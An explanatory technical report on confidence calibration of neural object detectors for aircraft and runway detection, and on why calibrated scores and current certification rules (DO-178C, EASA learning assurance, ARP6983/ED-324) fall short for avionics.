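Some baselines were also undertrained. On Cityscapes, a much smaller collection of street scenes, D-DETR had a calibration error of 13.8, against 8.4 for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both four times longer and on larger images, D-DETR had the lower error, 2.9 against 4.0. Its average precision also rose, from 26.8 to 36.1. Poor training had therefore caused much of D-DETR's apparent calibration problem.

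### Recalibrating a trained detector

Common methods for correcting confidence scores leave the network unchanged and convert each score into a new one. Developers run the network on held-out images, mark each detection as correct or incorrect, and fit a function that maps the original scores to the observed results. The images must be new to the network because its scores on training images reflect answers it has already learned.

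**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax or sigmoid. Fitting selects the T that maximises the likelihood of the correct labels. A T above 1 moves scores towards the middle, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

**Platt scaling** has two adjustable numbers. For a logit z, *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives the new score as

sigmoid(a × z + b)

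where a stretches or compresses the logits and b shifts them all up or down.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher old score should never produce a lower new one. It sorts the detections by score. Wherever the share of correct detections falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring groups and uses their combined share as the new score, so the new score rises in steps. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) notes that this flexible method can be very effective with enough data but overfits small samples, where Platt scaling is safer because it fits only two numbers.

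The next table shows the results of applying all three to the invented detector, with T = 1.45, a = 0.76 and b = −0.16. The calculation uses each bin's mean score for every detection in that bin.

| Old score | Share correct | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Temperature scaling cannot change a sigmoid score of 0.50, because the logit of that score is zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. Platt scaling can change it because it also adds a constant to the logit. The isotonic column looks perfect only because the isotonic fit was checked on the same detections it was fitted to.

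Kuzucu and colleagues fit a separate function for each category, in four steps:

1. Discard detections below a first threshold, so that the mass of low scores does not dominate the fit.
2. Fit the Platt or isotonic function to the remaining detections.
3. Choose a second threshold for the converted scores.
4. In use, apply the first threshold, the function and the second threshold in that order.

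They tried this on 14 detectors. Before the repair, LaECE₀ on COCO ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 percentage points. Isotonic regression brought all of them to between 6.7 and 8.9, with almost no change in accuracy. For D-DETR they also tested on other images, some of them altered or from another source:

| Test images | LaECE₀ without repair | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
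| COCO, artificially degraded | 14.6 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes, artificially degraded | 21.4 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Recalibration still worked fairly well in fog but made calibration slightly worse on images from another collection. Its effect also depends on how "correct" is defined. Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE cut that error on COCO from 12.8 to 0.9 but raised another calibration error, LaECE, from 13.2 to 16.3. Developers therefore have to decide what the score should mean before they recalibrate it.

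None of these functions finds an aircraft that the network missed. Temperature and Platt scaling (with a positive a) keep the detections in the same order, so moving the threshold instead would have the same effect on which boxes pass. In the example, a threshold of 0.82 after temperature scaling lets through the same detections as 0.90 before it. *VERDICT* (2026), which concerns reading fields from documents, reports that fitting a temperature on 100 labelled examples reduced the ECE in all eight unfamiliar settings, but notes that anyone with those labels could have adjusted the threshold directly.

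A detector can also be well calibrated on average while its scores for individual boxes are far off. The best-calibrated detector in Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison, Co-DETR, had a LaECE₀ of 6.7 after isotonic regression, yet its individual scores differed from the actual IoU by 19.3 percentage points on average. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), which studies uncertainty in box positions, explains that temperature scaling and isotonic regression optimise the fit over the whole recalibration set and guarantee nothing for each detection.

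### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Another approach is to obtain several predictions for the same image and see how much they differ. An ordinary network is deterministic, so running it twice returns the same numbers.

An ensemble consists of several networks, trained from different random starting weights or on different selections of images. Each network processes the image, and the software then matches overlapping boxes, averages their scores and calculates the spread. Suppose five networks score one box 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60, and another 0.95, 0.20, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.90. Both means are 0.60, but the scores for the second box vary far more, which a single score would not show.

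Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal values at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run each image through the network perhaps 10 or 20 times, with a different random selection each time. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Kraus and Dietmayer added Monte Carlo dropout to YOLOv3 and also trained it to predict the variance of its boxes. Boxes with lower uncertainty tended to overlap the true ones better, but the uncertainty values were not calibrated.

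Both methods add a lot of computation. Five networks need five times the arithmetic and memory of one. Dropout stores only one set of weights but repeats every calculation after the first dropout layer. The runway networks in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) process 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop, so running five in turn would reduce the rate to 6 to 12. Klushyn and colleagues instead estimate position uncertainty by adding layers to a single YOLO network, which increases its arithmetic by 4 to 16%. Dropout's random selections can also produce different outputs for the same image, which complicates testing, although developers could fix the selections in advance.

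Disagreement between the networks is most useful for identifying images that lie outside what they learned, and less useful when the image contains too little information. Cima and colleagues show a photograph in which a helicopter occupies one pixel out of 12 million. Five networks would all receive that same pixel and could easily all miss the helicopter. The spread of the networks' outputs isn't a probability either, so developers must calibrate it like any other score.

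### Results for runways and aircraft

Calibration figures for the category score are hard to find in aviation papers from 2025 and 2026, which mostly address position. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) widens the boxes of YOLO runway detectors to allow for placement errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance* and Klushyn and colleagues both calibrate the estimated positions of runway corners. Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, point out that a detector's single score per object does not quantify the uncertainty of each corner. Their method leaves the trained network's outputs unchanged, partly because a change could require renewed evaluation or certification. The same reason supports recalibrating category scores after training instead of altering the loss.

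*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection, shows that real drones can get very low scores. Its test used 121 colour-video sequences with 28,017 labelled boxes. At a score threshold of 0.001, the detector's output included correct detections and about 16,500 false alarms. At 0.1, which is still very permissive, almost none of the correct detections survived the tracking stage. The tracker started a new track only for scores above 0.7, and few of the real drones seem to have reached that.

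## Why does even a calibrated score fall short of what avionics requires?

Suppose a detector has been recalibrated so well that, on held-out images, exactly 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. The score is then reliable for those boxes as a group. Certification, however, depends on whether a function of the aircraft will fail more often than its failure condition allows. A calibrated score is not enough to determine most of that. For example, it doesn't measure how often the detector misses other aircraft entirely.

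### Missed aircraft have no score

A detector scores only the boxes it reports, so calibration does not measure how many aircraft it misses. On a test set with 100 aircraft, one detector might return 100 boxes scored 0.9, of which 90 are correct, while another returns 50 boxes scored 0.9, of which 45 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first misses 10 aircraft and the second misses 55.

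Misses matter so much because the crew gets no warning of them. In their hazard assessment of a traffic detector that only advises the pilot, Cima and colleagues rate total loss of the function as minor if the system tells the crew about it. They rate an unannounced loss as major, or as hazardous if another aircraft is a threat at the time, because the crew may not see that aircraft soon enough. The system could issue a caution when a reported box has a low score, but a missed aircraft produces no box and therefore no score.

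The network scores thousands of candidates before discarding the weak ones. If the discarded candidates' scores were also calibrated, the chance that an apparently empty image contains an aircraft would be at most their sum. With 8,400 candidates, keeping that sum below one in a million requires an average score of about one in 8 billion. Developers could confirm such a figure only by labelling millions of apparently empty images and counting the aircraft in them, which would measure missed detections directly, without needing the score.

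### An average can hide the hard cases

A score can be calibrated overall even if it is too low in some conditions and too high in others, as in the earlier example of near and distant aircraft. Suppose half of the boxes scored 0.90 are against the sky and are right 99% of the time, while the other half are against the ground and are right 81% of the time. Together they are right 90% of the time, so the score is calibrated, but software that accepts them all is wrong 1% of the time against the sky and 19% of the time against the ground.

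The FAA's limits per flight hour are also averages, taken over all the flights of an aeroplane type, so averaging alone is no reason to reject the score. But calibration averages over whatever mixture of images the developers collected, which may differ from the mixture in service. If 80% of the boxes in service showed aircraft against the ground, only 84.6% of all the boxes would be correct. Hard cases also come in clusters, since an aircraft that flies low over a city for half an hour has difficult backgrounds the whole time.

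The usual guarantee for a network's accuracy has the same weakness. In Cima and colleagues' formulation, the expected error in service is below the error measured in development plus a margin that shrinks with more data. This holds on average over the whole operating space, so they want developers to measure the error in separate parts of that space as well. Such checks work for conditions that someone has thought of and recorded. Five distance bands, four kinds of light, three backgrounds and three aircraft types already make 180 combinations. At 1,000 labelled detections each, these would require 180,000 in total, and every combination would still contain easier and harder images.

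A calibrated score can be useless. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day. If that figure matches the yearly share of rainy days, the forecasts are calibrated. Similarly, a detector that scored every box 0.90 could pass a calibration test if 90% of its boxes were correct. Engineers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive the predictions are.

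### Unfamiliar images can get high scores

Calibration holds for images like those used to measure it, but may fail on different ones. Many neural networks use ReLU, a function applied between layers that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers using ReLU can give scores arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs far from their training data.

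The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiply all the values of an input by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the input eventually enters one of them and stays there.
3. From then on each logit grows or falls at a constant rate. Except in rare cases, one category's logit has a higher rate than all the others, so its lead keeps increasing.
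4. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so that category's score approaches 1.

In an invented example with two categories and a lead of 0.2 × α, the score is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Temperature scaling cannot stop the score from approaching 1 as α grows, because a temperature of 2 halves the lead but doubling α restores it.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be scaled up forever. Their experiments are therefore more relevant. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles, and recorded its highest score for each of various other images. As a remedy, they also tried training the network to give all categories equal scores on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's score.

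| Images | Average top score, ordinary training | Average top score, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Other everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.00 | 0.11 |

With ordinary training, a score threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The remedy worked well on noise and house numbers but made no difference on everyday objects, which look most like the training images. This is discouraging for aviation, where an unfamiliar object is more likely to be an odd-looking drone than noise.

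These networks were classifiers that had to choose one of ten categories, whereas a detector is also trained on a great deal of background and can reject every category. Recent YOLO networks also use a smooth variant of ReLU, which the proof does not cover. In a ReLU detector with sigmoid scores, the same reasoning implies that each category's score would move towards either 0 or 1, so an unfamiliar object could produce a confident false alarm or no box at all.

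*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance* also warns that its network's stated uncertainty about runway corners can be expected to be calibrated only on data for which the network generalises well. On other data, the network may make large errors while reporting low uncertainty. Engineers can add a separate monitor to catch unfamiliar images, but Dario and colleagues point out that a network can succeed on some unfamiliar images and fail on some familiar ones.

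### The same network produces the answer and the score

The box and its score come from the same weights and the same pixels, so a single defect can make both wrong. For example, if the people who labelled the training images marked distant hang-gliders as birds, the network will learn to give hang-gliders a high bird score. If they made the same mistake in the calibration images, the calibration test will count those answers as correct.

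Developers calibrate the score against labels that the network did not produce, but those labels support the score only across the labelled images as a group. In flight, nothing independent of the network confirms the score of an individual box. If a low score is the only protection against a wrong box, the same network error can produce the wrong box and give it a high score. Avionics designers normally avoid this dependence for severe failure conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance* therefore adds a check of the predicted corners against the known shape of the runway.

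### From images to flight hours

Test results for detectors usually count images or boxes, while aviation limits count flight hours. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the conversion for conventional flight software. If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

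P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n × p)

A system that receives ten inputs a second processes 360,000 during a 10-hour flight. If the permitted probability of failure for the flight is one in a billion, the probability of failure on each input must not exceed about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a detector that processes ten images a second and has a failure limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the same calculation allows one failure in 3.6 billion images. A detector that erred on one image in a thousand would fail 3.6 million times as often as the limit allows.

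That comparison makes the detector look worse than it is, because an aircraft missed in one image can usually still be detected a tenth of a second later. The failure that matters is a long run of misses, which the formula cannot predict because it treats every input as independent.

Suppose a detector misses the aircraft in 10% of images, and ten misses in a row make the warning too late. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing any given ten consecutive images is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Now suppose the overall miss rate is still 10% but varies by encounter. In nine out of ten encounters the detector misses 1% of images, and in the remaining one, with the other aircraft low against a forest, it misses 91%. The probability of missing all ten images is then about 0.1 × 0.91¹⁰ = 0.039, or one in 26.

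Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some errors are isolated, and the network gets the next, slightly different image right. Others occur because the network had little training data for similar images or because the task is harder on them, and an error in one image then makes an error in the next more likely. Only measurements on continuous image sequences can show how often a detector makes each kind of error.

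For false alarms, multiplying the per-image error rate by the number of images can overstate how often alerts occur. At ten images a second, a detector that draws a false box in one image out of 10,000 would produce 3.6 false boxes an hour. If each cloud edge that causes a false box does so in 36 consecutive images, the false boxes amount to only one false alert every ten hours.

For missed traffic, a more sensible calculation counts encounters:

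failures per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × share of encounters detected too late

If a conflicting aircraft appears once in 100 flight hours (again an invented figure), a limit of one in 10 million per hour allows one late detection in 100,000 encounters. The share detected too late has to be measured in tests on whole encounters, because it can't be derived from the score or the miss rate per image.

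### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Suppose a detector completes n flight hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λ × n). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The table applies this bound to the limits for large aeroplanes, using the fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

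| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying without a break | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the major case would need about 470,000 hours. Retraining the network to remove the failure does not shorten the testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that in safety-critical software there is no limit to the damage a bad correction can do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a correction except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. The argument is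 at least as strong for a network, because retraining can change every weight.

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the question from the other side, asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The observer must have seen a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Someone with strong earlier evidence could accept a shorter test, but almost all of their confidence would then come from that earlier evidence. According to the paper, this method and the conventional one behind the 3/n rule generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs.

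Computers can replay recorded flights faster than real time. At 1,000 images a second, one machine could process 300,000 hours of video in about four months, which is feasible for a major failure condition. It is harder to collect 300,000 hours of varied flight and establish what was in the sky. An airline fleet could record the video in a few weeks, with the detector running in the background and its output unused. Transponders would reveal many of the aircraft present, but not the non-cooperative traffic for which the camera is most needed.

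Testing with staged or simulated encounters takes fewer hours because it skips the uneventful flying between conflicts. The 3/n rule still applies, so showing fewer than one late detection in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters without one. The encounters must also resemble real ones in kind and proportion, and showing that they do is a large part of testing on recorded and synthetic images. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment works correctly and whether each output was judged correctly.

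Conventional software, the subject of both 1993 papers, has never met this standard either, and authorities accept it on the strength of its development process. But Littlewood and Strigini observe in the 2011 article that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. For a short program with a clear specification, freedom from faults is at least a reasonable hope. Nobody expects a detector never to miss an aircraft, so its developers need statistics to argue that it errs rarely enough. The calculation is therefore less of an obstacle for a pilot's aid whose failure condition is minor or major than for a detector that steers an airliner by itself.

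### What scores are still good for

Ranking is the least demanding use of the scores, because they only have to put correct boxes above wrong ones. Duplicate removal relies on ranking, and a display with limited space can use it to show the best candidates first. Developers can check the ranking by measuring precision and recall at many thresholds, separately for near and distant aircraft, since a ranking that favours large objects may push faint ones off the list.

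Developers can choose a threshold without calibrating the scores, by counting misses and false alarms in each important condition on images from separate flights. Gariel and colleagues would allow worse performance in situations that are rare and less dangerous. If the threshold protects against a severe failure condition, the evidence has to cover whole encounters and enough flight hours.

Weighting measurements in a tracker is the most demanding use. In the runway system of *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance*, the software divides each corner's error by its predicted standard deviation and squares the result. A corner with a predicted standard deviation of 3 pixels therefore counts a ninth as much as one with 1 pixel. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel for a corner that is 10 pixels off, that corner shifts the aircraft's estimated position towards the error.

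A tracker also combines measurements from successive images. A common method, the Kalman filter, assumes that errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one image to the next. Suppose the error in an aircraft's measured position in each image has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Averaging 25 measurements with independent errors reduces this to 1 pixel. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 3.6 pixels, but the filter still calculates it as 1 pixel.

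Confidence scores can mislead a tracker in the same way. Starting from even odds, three independent detections with a calibrated score of 0.9 raise the probability that an aircraft is present to 0.999. If all three images show the same misleading patch of cloud, the probability should stay at 0.9. Developers who feed scores or position uncertainties into a tracker therefore have to measure calibration under operating conditions, test for systematic errors, and use continuous video to find out how long errors persist.

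## Which certification rules does a trained detector not fit, and what is proposed instead?

DO-178C sets out the development work that authorities rely on when they accept conventional flight software. It suits a detector's inference code much better than its weights. The code multiplies, adds and sorts, and developers can specify and test it like any other program. The weights are a file of numbers, often millions of them. Gariel and colleagues reasonably consider the weights at least as important as the code, since the same code would detect cats and dogs with different weights.

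*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and similar standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

### Tracing requirements to code

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. For example, "Warn the crew when another aircraft is less than 20 seconds away" might become "divide distance by closing speed ten times a second, and set the alert if the result is below 20", which takes a few lines of code. A reviewer must be able to trace each requirement to its code and each line of code back to a requirement. Developers must justify or delete any line that they can't trace to a requirement.

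A radar's detection function can pass such a review. In the textbook case, the probability that noise alone exceeds the radar's detection threshold is

P(false alarm) = e^(−T / N)

where T is the threshold and N is the average noise power. If the requirement allows one false alarm per million measurements, T must be 13.8 × N, and the programmer writes that number into the code. Gariel and colleagues mention the constant false alarm rate algorithm, which estimates N from the surrounding echoes so that the rate stays about the same when the background changes. Anyone who doubts the 13.8 can derive it again from the physics of noise. This is what they mean by analysing a radar from the bottom up.

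With a camera and a network, engineers have to work from the top down, starting from measured results, because no formula converts a permitted false-alarm rate into a confidence threshold. Individual weights are even harder to trace to requirements. A weight of 0.0371 in the fortieth layer, for example, contributes to every bounding box but has no requirement of its own and no meaning that a reviewer could check.

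The requirements at the top of the chain are also weak, because nobody can write down what an aircraft looks like in pixels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the system's intended behaviour emerges from training rather than from "shall" statements. The labelled images in effect become part of the specification, so a labelling error is also an error in the requirements.

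### Structural coverage

Developers who follow DO-178C write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. For "alert if the other aircraft is within 1,500 metres and approaching", one test could be enough at level C, two at level B and three at level A. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

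Code coverage is nearly worthless as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A convolution is a loop of multiplications and additions, and processing a single picture of empty sky executes all of that code. The ReLU function has one branch for positive values and one for negative, but an ordinary image sends thousands of values down each. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Developers could therefore report full coverage without testing the network on any image of a helicopter or a low sun.

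### Unintended function

Coverage supports the broader rule that software should do what its requirements describe and nothing else. In a conventional program, an unintended function usually sits in an identifiable piece of code that the developers can remove.

Suppose nearly all the aircraft in a detector's training images are above the horizon. The network may learn to recognize an aircraft as a dark shape surrounded by sky, and it would then miss aircraft against the ground. Tests on images from similar flights would not reveal this fault. Developers who did discover it could not remove it by deleting part of the network, because the weights that cause the misses also produce the correct detections.

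The FAA has used a definition that avoids part of this difficulty. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA calls a model's output "intended behavior" when the input lies within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the network is meant to work, and "unintended behavior" when the input lies outside it. The distinction is clear, but if the network misses an aircraft against a forest, in permitted weather and at a permitted distance, the miss is classed as intended behavior and counts only as part of the error rate.

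### Verification against requirements

A conventional test has an expected result. For example, an alert that must come on below 20 seconds should be on at 19 seconds, and if it isn't, the developers have found something to correct. A detector required to find every aircraft within 1,500 metres would fail sooner or later, so a workable requirement has to be statistical, such as finding at least 95% of them. A detector that finds 960 of 1,000 test aircraft would then pass with 40 known misses, and retraining it to correct those could create others. The result also depends on which 1,000 aircraft the developers chose.

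### What a frozen network does satisfy

Several ordinary certification requirements are easier for a trained detector to meet. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the inference code and the input image. If the network is frozen and deterministic, only the image changes in flight, so an investigator could reproduce a missed detection by replaying the recorded image.

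The European standards body EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" on its working group's page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*. That is misleading for a frozen detector, whose outputs Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as neither random nor unpredictable. Some graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which can change the last digits of a score, but developers can keep the order constant.

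Timing is manageable too, because the network performs the same number of operations on every image. Removing duplicate boxes takes longer when there are many, so the developers need to limit how many they keep. Gariel and colleagues expect traditional methods to work for runtime requirements, including delay and execution errors. They also want the network to be stable, because a nonlinear function that always gives the same answer for the same image can still give quite different answers for two nearly identical images.

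### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's main replacement is learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the trained model performs as required, including on new and disturbed inputs. EASA and Daedalean developed the idea in a joint project. According to EASA, they also developed the W-shaped assurance cycle in the project's first report.

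Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side descends from the aircraft's requirements to the detailed design, and the right side climbs back through tests at each level. The W has a second V for the learning. For a traffic detector, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers derive the detector's requirements from the system and its safety assessment, and define the ODD. The requirements apply to a "machine-learning constituent", which consists of the network and the processing immediately before and after it.
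2. They collect and label images, split them into separate sets, and check them for completeness, accuracy and correct labels. EASA numbers these data-quality objectives DM-07 and DM-08.
3. They choose the type of network and the performance measures, and record the training computers and software. If they want to rely on the training process as evidence, they must also qualify those tools (LM-03). EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible.
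4. They train the network and tune it on the validation images, keeping records from which they can trace a finished version to its exact data and settings.
5. They test the trained model on independent data against the chosen measures (LM-02 and LM-05), examine its response to disturbed and unusual images, and give a quantified bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs (LM-04).
6. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it (LM-06).
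7. They test the converted model on that computer, integrate it with the rest of the system, and verify it against the requirements from step 1. The conventional standards for software and hardware apply to the implementation.

The sixth step matters because rounding the weights can change what the detector reports. Developers often round them from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which have only 256 possible values, to save memory and time. In a hypothetical case, this lowers a distant aircraft's score from 0.52 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.50, the aircraft disappears from the output, though the average precision over the test set may hardly change. Developers therefore need to compare the individual detections before and after rounding, as well as the average precision. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that nobody can check whether the two versions match by examining the software or the hardware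 alone.

In the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) propose much the same evidence. They want proof of performance during development, for the finished model, and for the executable version. They do not specify how much evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality, which a manufacturer needs to know to plan a test campaign.

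None of these steps explains an individual weight. The records link the network to its data, and the ODD links its outputs to the conditions the developers declared. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest guidance, quotes the agency calling this second link a "proxy" for traceability. It is weaker than traceability itself because an output can be wrong even well inside the declared conditions.

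### From guidance to European law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements apply to an aircraft detector through aviation rules, which EASA has to draft, rather than directly.

Its first draft is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to that chapter of the Act. The specifications are general, and a second proposal will connect them to particular fields of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. Until binding rules exist, EASA can set special conditions for a single project,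 based on its published guidance.

That guidance is a series of concept papers. EASA said the second issue, from March 2024, offers usable objectives but is not definitive or detailed guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a third, "Proposed Issue 03", for comment until 12 August. It covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, and a higher degree of autonomy.

EASA (2026) classifies systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The sign reader that speaks to the pilot is Level 1, the version that can brake is Level 2, and the one that guides an autonomous aircraft is Level 3. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. This classification is separate from the design assurance level.

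The NPA would require organisations to define the operating conditions and show that the training, validation and test images represent them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article for which EASA answered questions, lists traceable data, independence between the sets, quality controls and checks on labelling. For a traffic detector, the hard part is likely to be showing that the images are representative, because close encounters with non-cooperative aircraft are rare and hard to stage for image collection.

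Performance has to meet measurable targets under those conditions, and EASA also includes behaviour on data outside those conditions. EASA names uncertainty in outcomes as a problem the proposal addresses. A high confidence score on one box would not satisfy LM-04, which concerns the error over many images.

In service, organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The questions that EASA suggests to other authorities also cover data drift (a gradual change in the inputs), misuse and unexpected behaviour. Monitoring would reveal false alarms given to a crew fairly quickly, but missed aircraft are harder to find, because an aircraft that neither the detector nor the pilot noticed is recorded only if another sensor detected it.

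Halldale's article also quotes two deliberate restrictions. First, safety-related systems may not continue learning in operation, so any update has to go through a controlled change process. Second, EASA would limit how critical the first systems can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items. They add that a network does not get a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system. The limit on level A and B items would rule out a runway detector that needs level A on an airliner, but perhaps not the same detector at level C on a light single-engine aeroplane.

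Proposed Issue 03 could soften this somewhat. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA suggests lowering the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a fixed floor. A camera that helps pilots find aircraft without transponders would be an obvious candidate, since pilots otherwise have to spot them by eye. But the manufacturer would have to demonstrate the benefit, and pilots who trust the camera may look out of the window less.

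### A joint standard that is still a draft

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, so that an applicant could follow one text and satisfy authorities on both sides of the Atlantic.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard has not been published. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It expects the supporting information and worked use cases only in June 2027, so applicants would get the standard without its examples even if it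 is published on time.

The draft standard covers frozen models trained on labelled examples, up to level C. Engineers must still carry out the functional hazard assessment, and if it results in level A or B, they cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The first issue also omits information security and human factors, which matter for a display meant to change where a pilot looks.

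Its main structural idea is again the machine-learning constituent, which can contain several conventional pieces of software and hardware or be one part of a single piece. Either way, engineers treat it as one unit for assurance. Ordinary system engineering applies above it and DO-178C applies below it, so the existing standards can stay as they are.

In its presentation, the committee treats a deployed model like any other software. The model is either correct and qualified, possibly with open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. The same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so a detector can be "correct" while missing 4% of aircraft if the requirement allows 5%. Because qualification depends on the requirement, the requirement has to come from the hazard assessment rather than from what the network happens to achieve.

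### Overarching Properties

The FAA has funded work on a different idea. Instead of listing activities, the Overarching Properties name three conclusions that an applicant must support:

- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour matches what its users need.
- Correctness: the system behaves as described in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system beyond that description has no unacceptable effect on safety.

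The applicant writes a structured argument for each property, in which evidence supports premises and the premises support the conclusion. For a traffic detector, the argument for intent might rest on a study of how early pilots need a warning, and the argument for correctness on tests of whole encounters. Innocuity is harder to argue because nobody can separate the unneeded part of a network from the rest. The applicant would have to argue about effects, for example that a box drawn around a bird causes only a harmless glance from the pilot.

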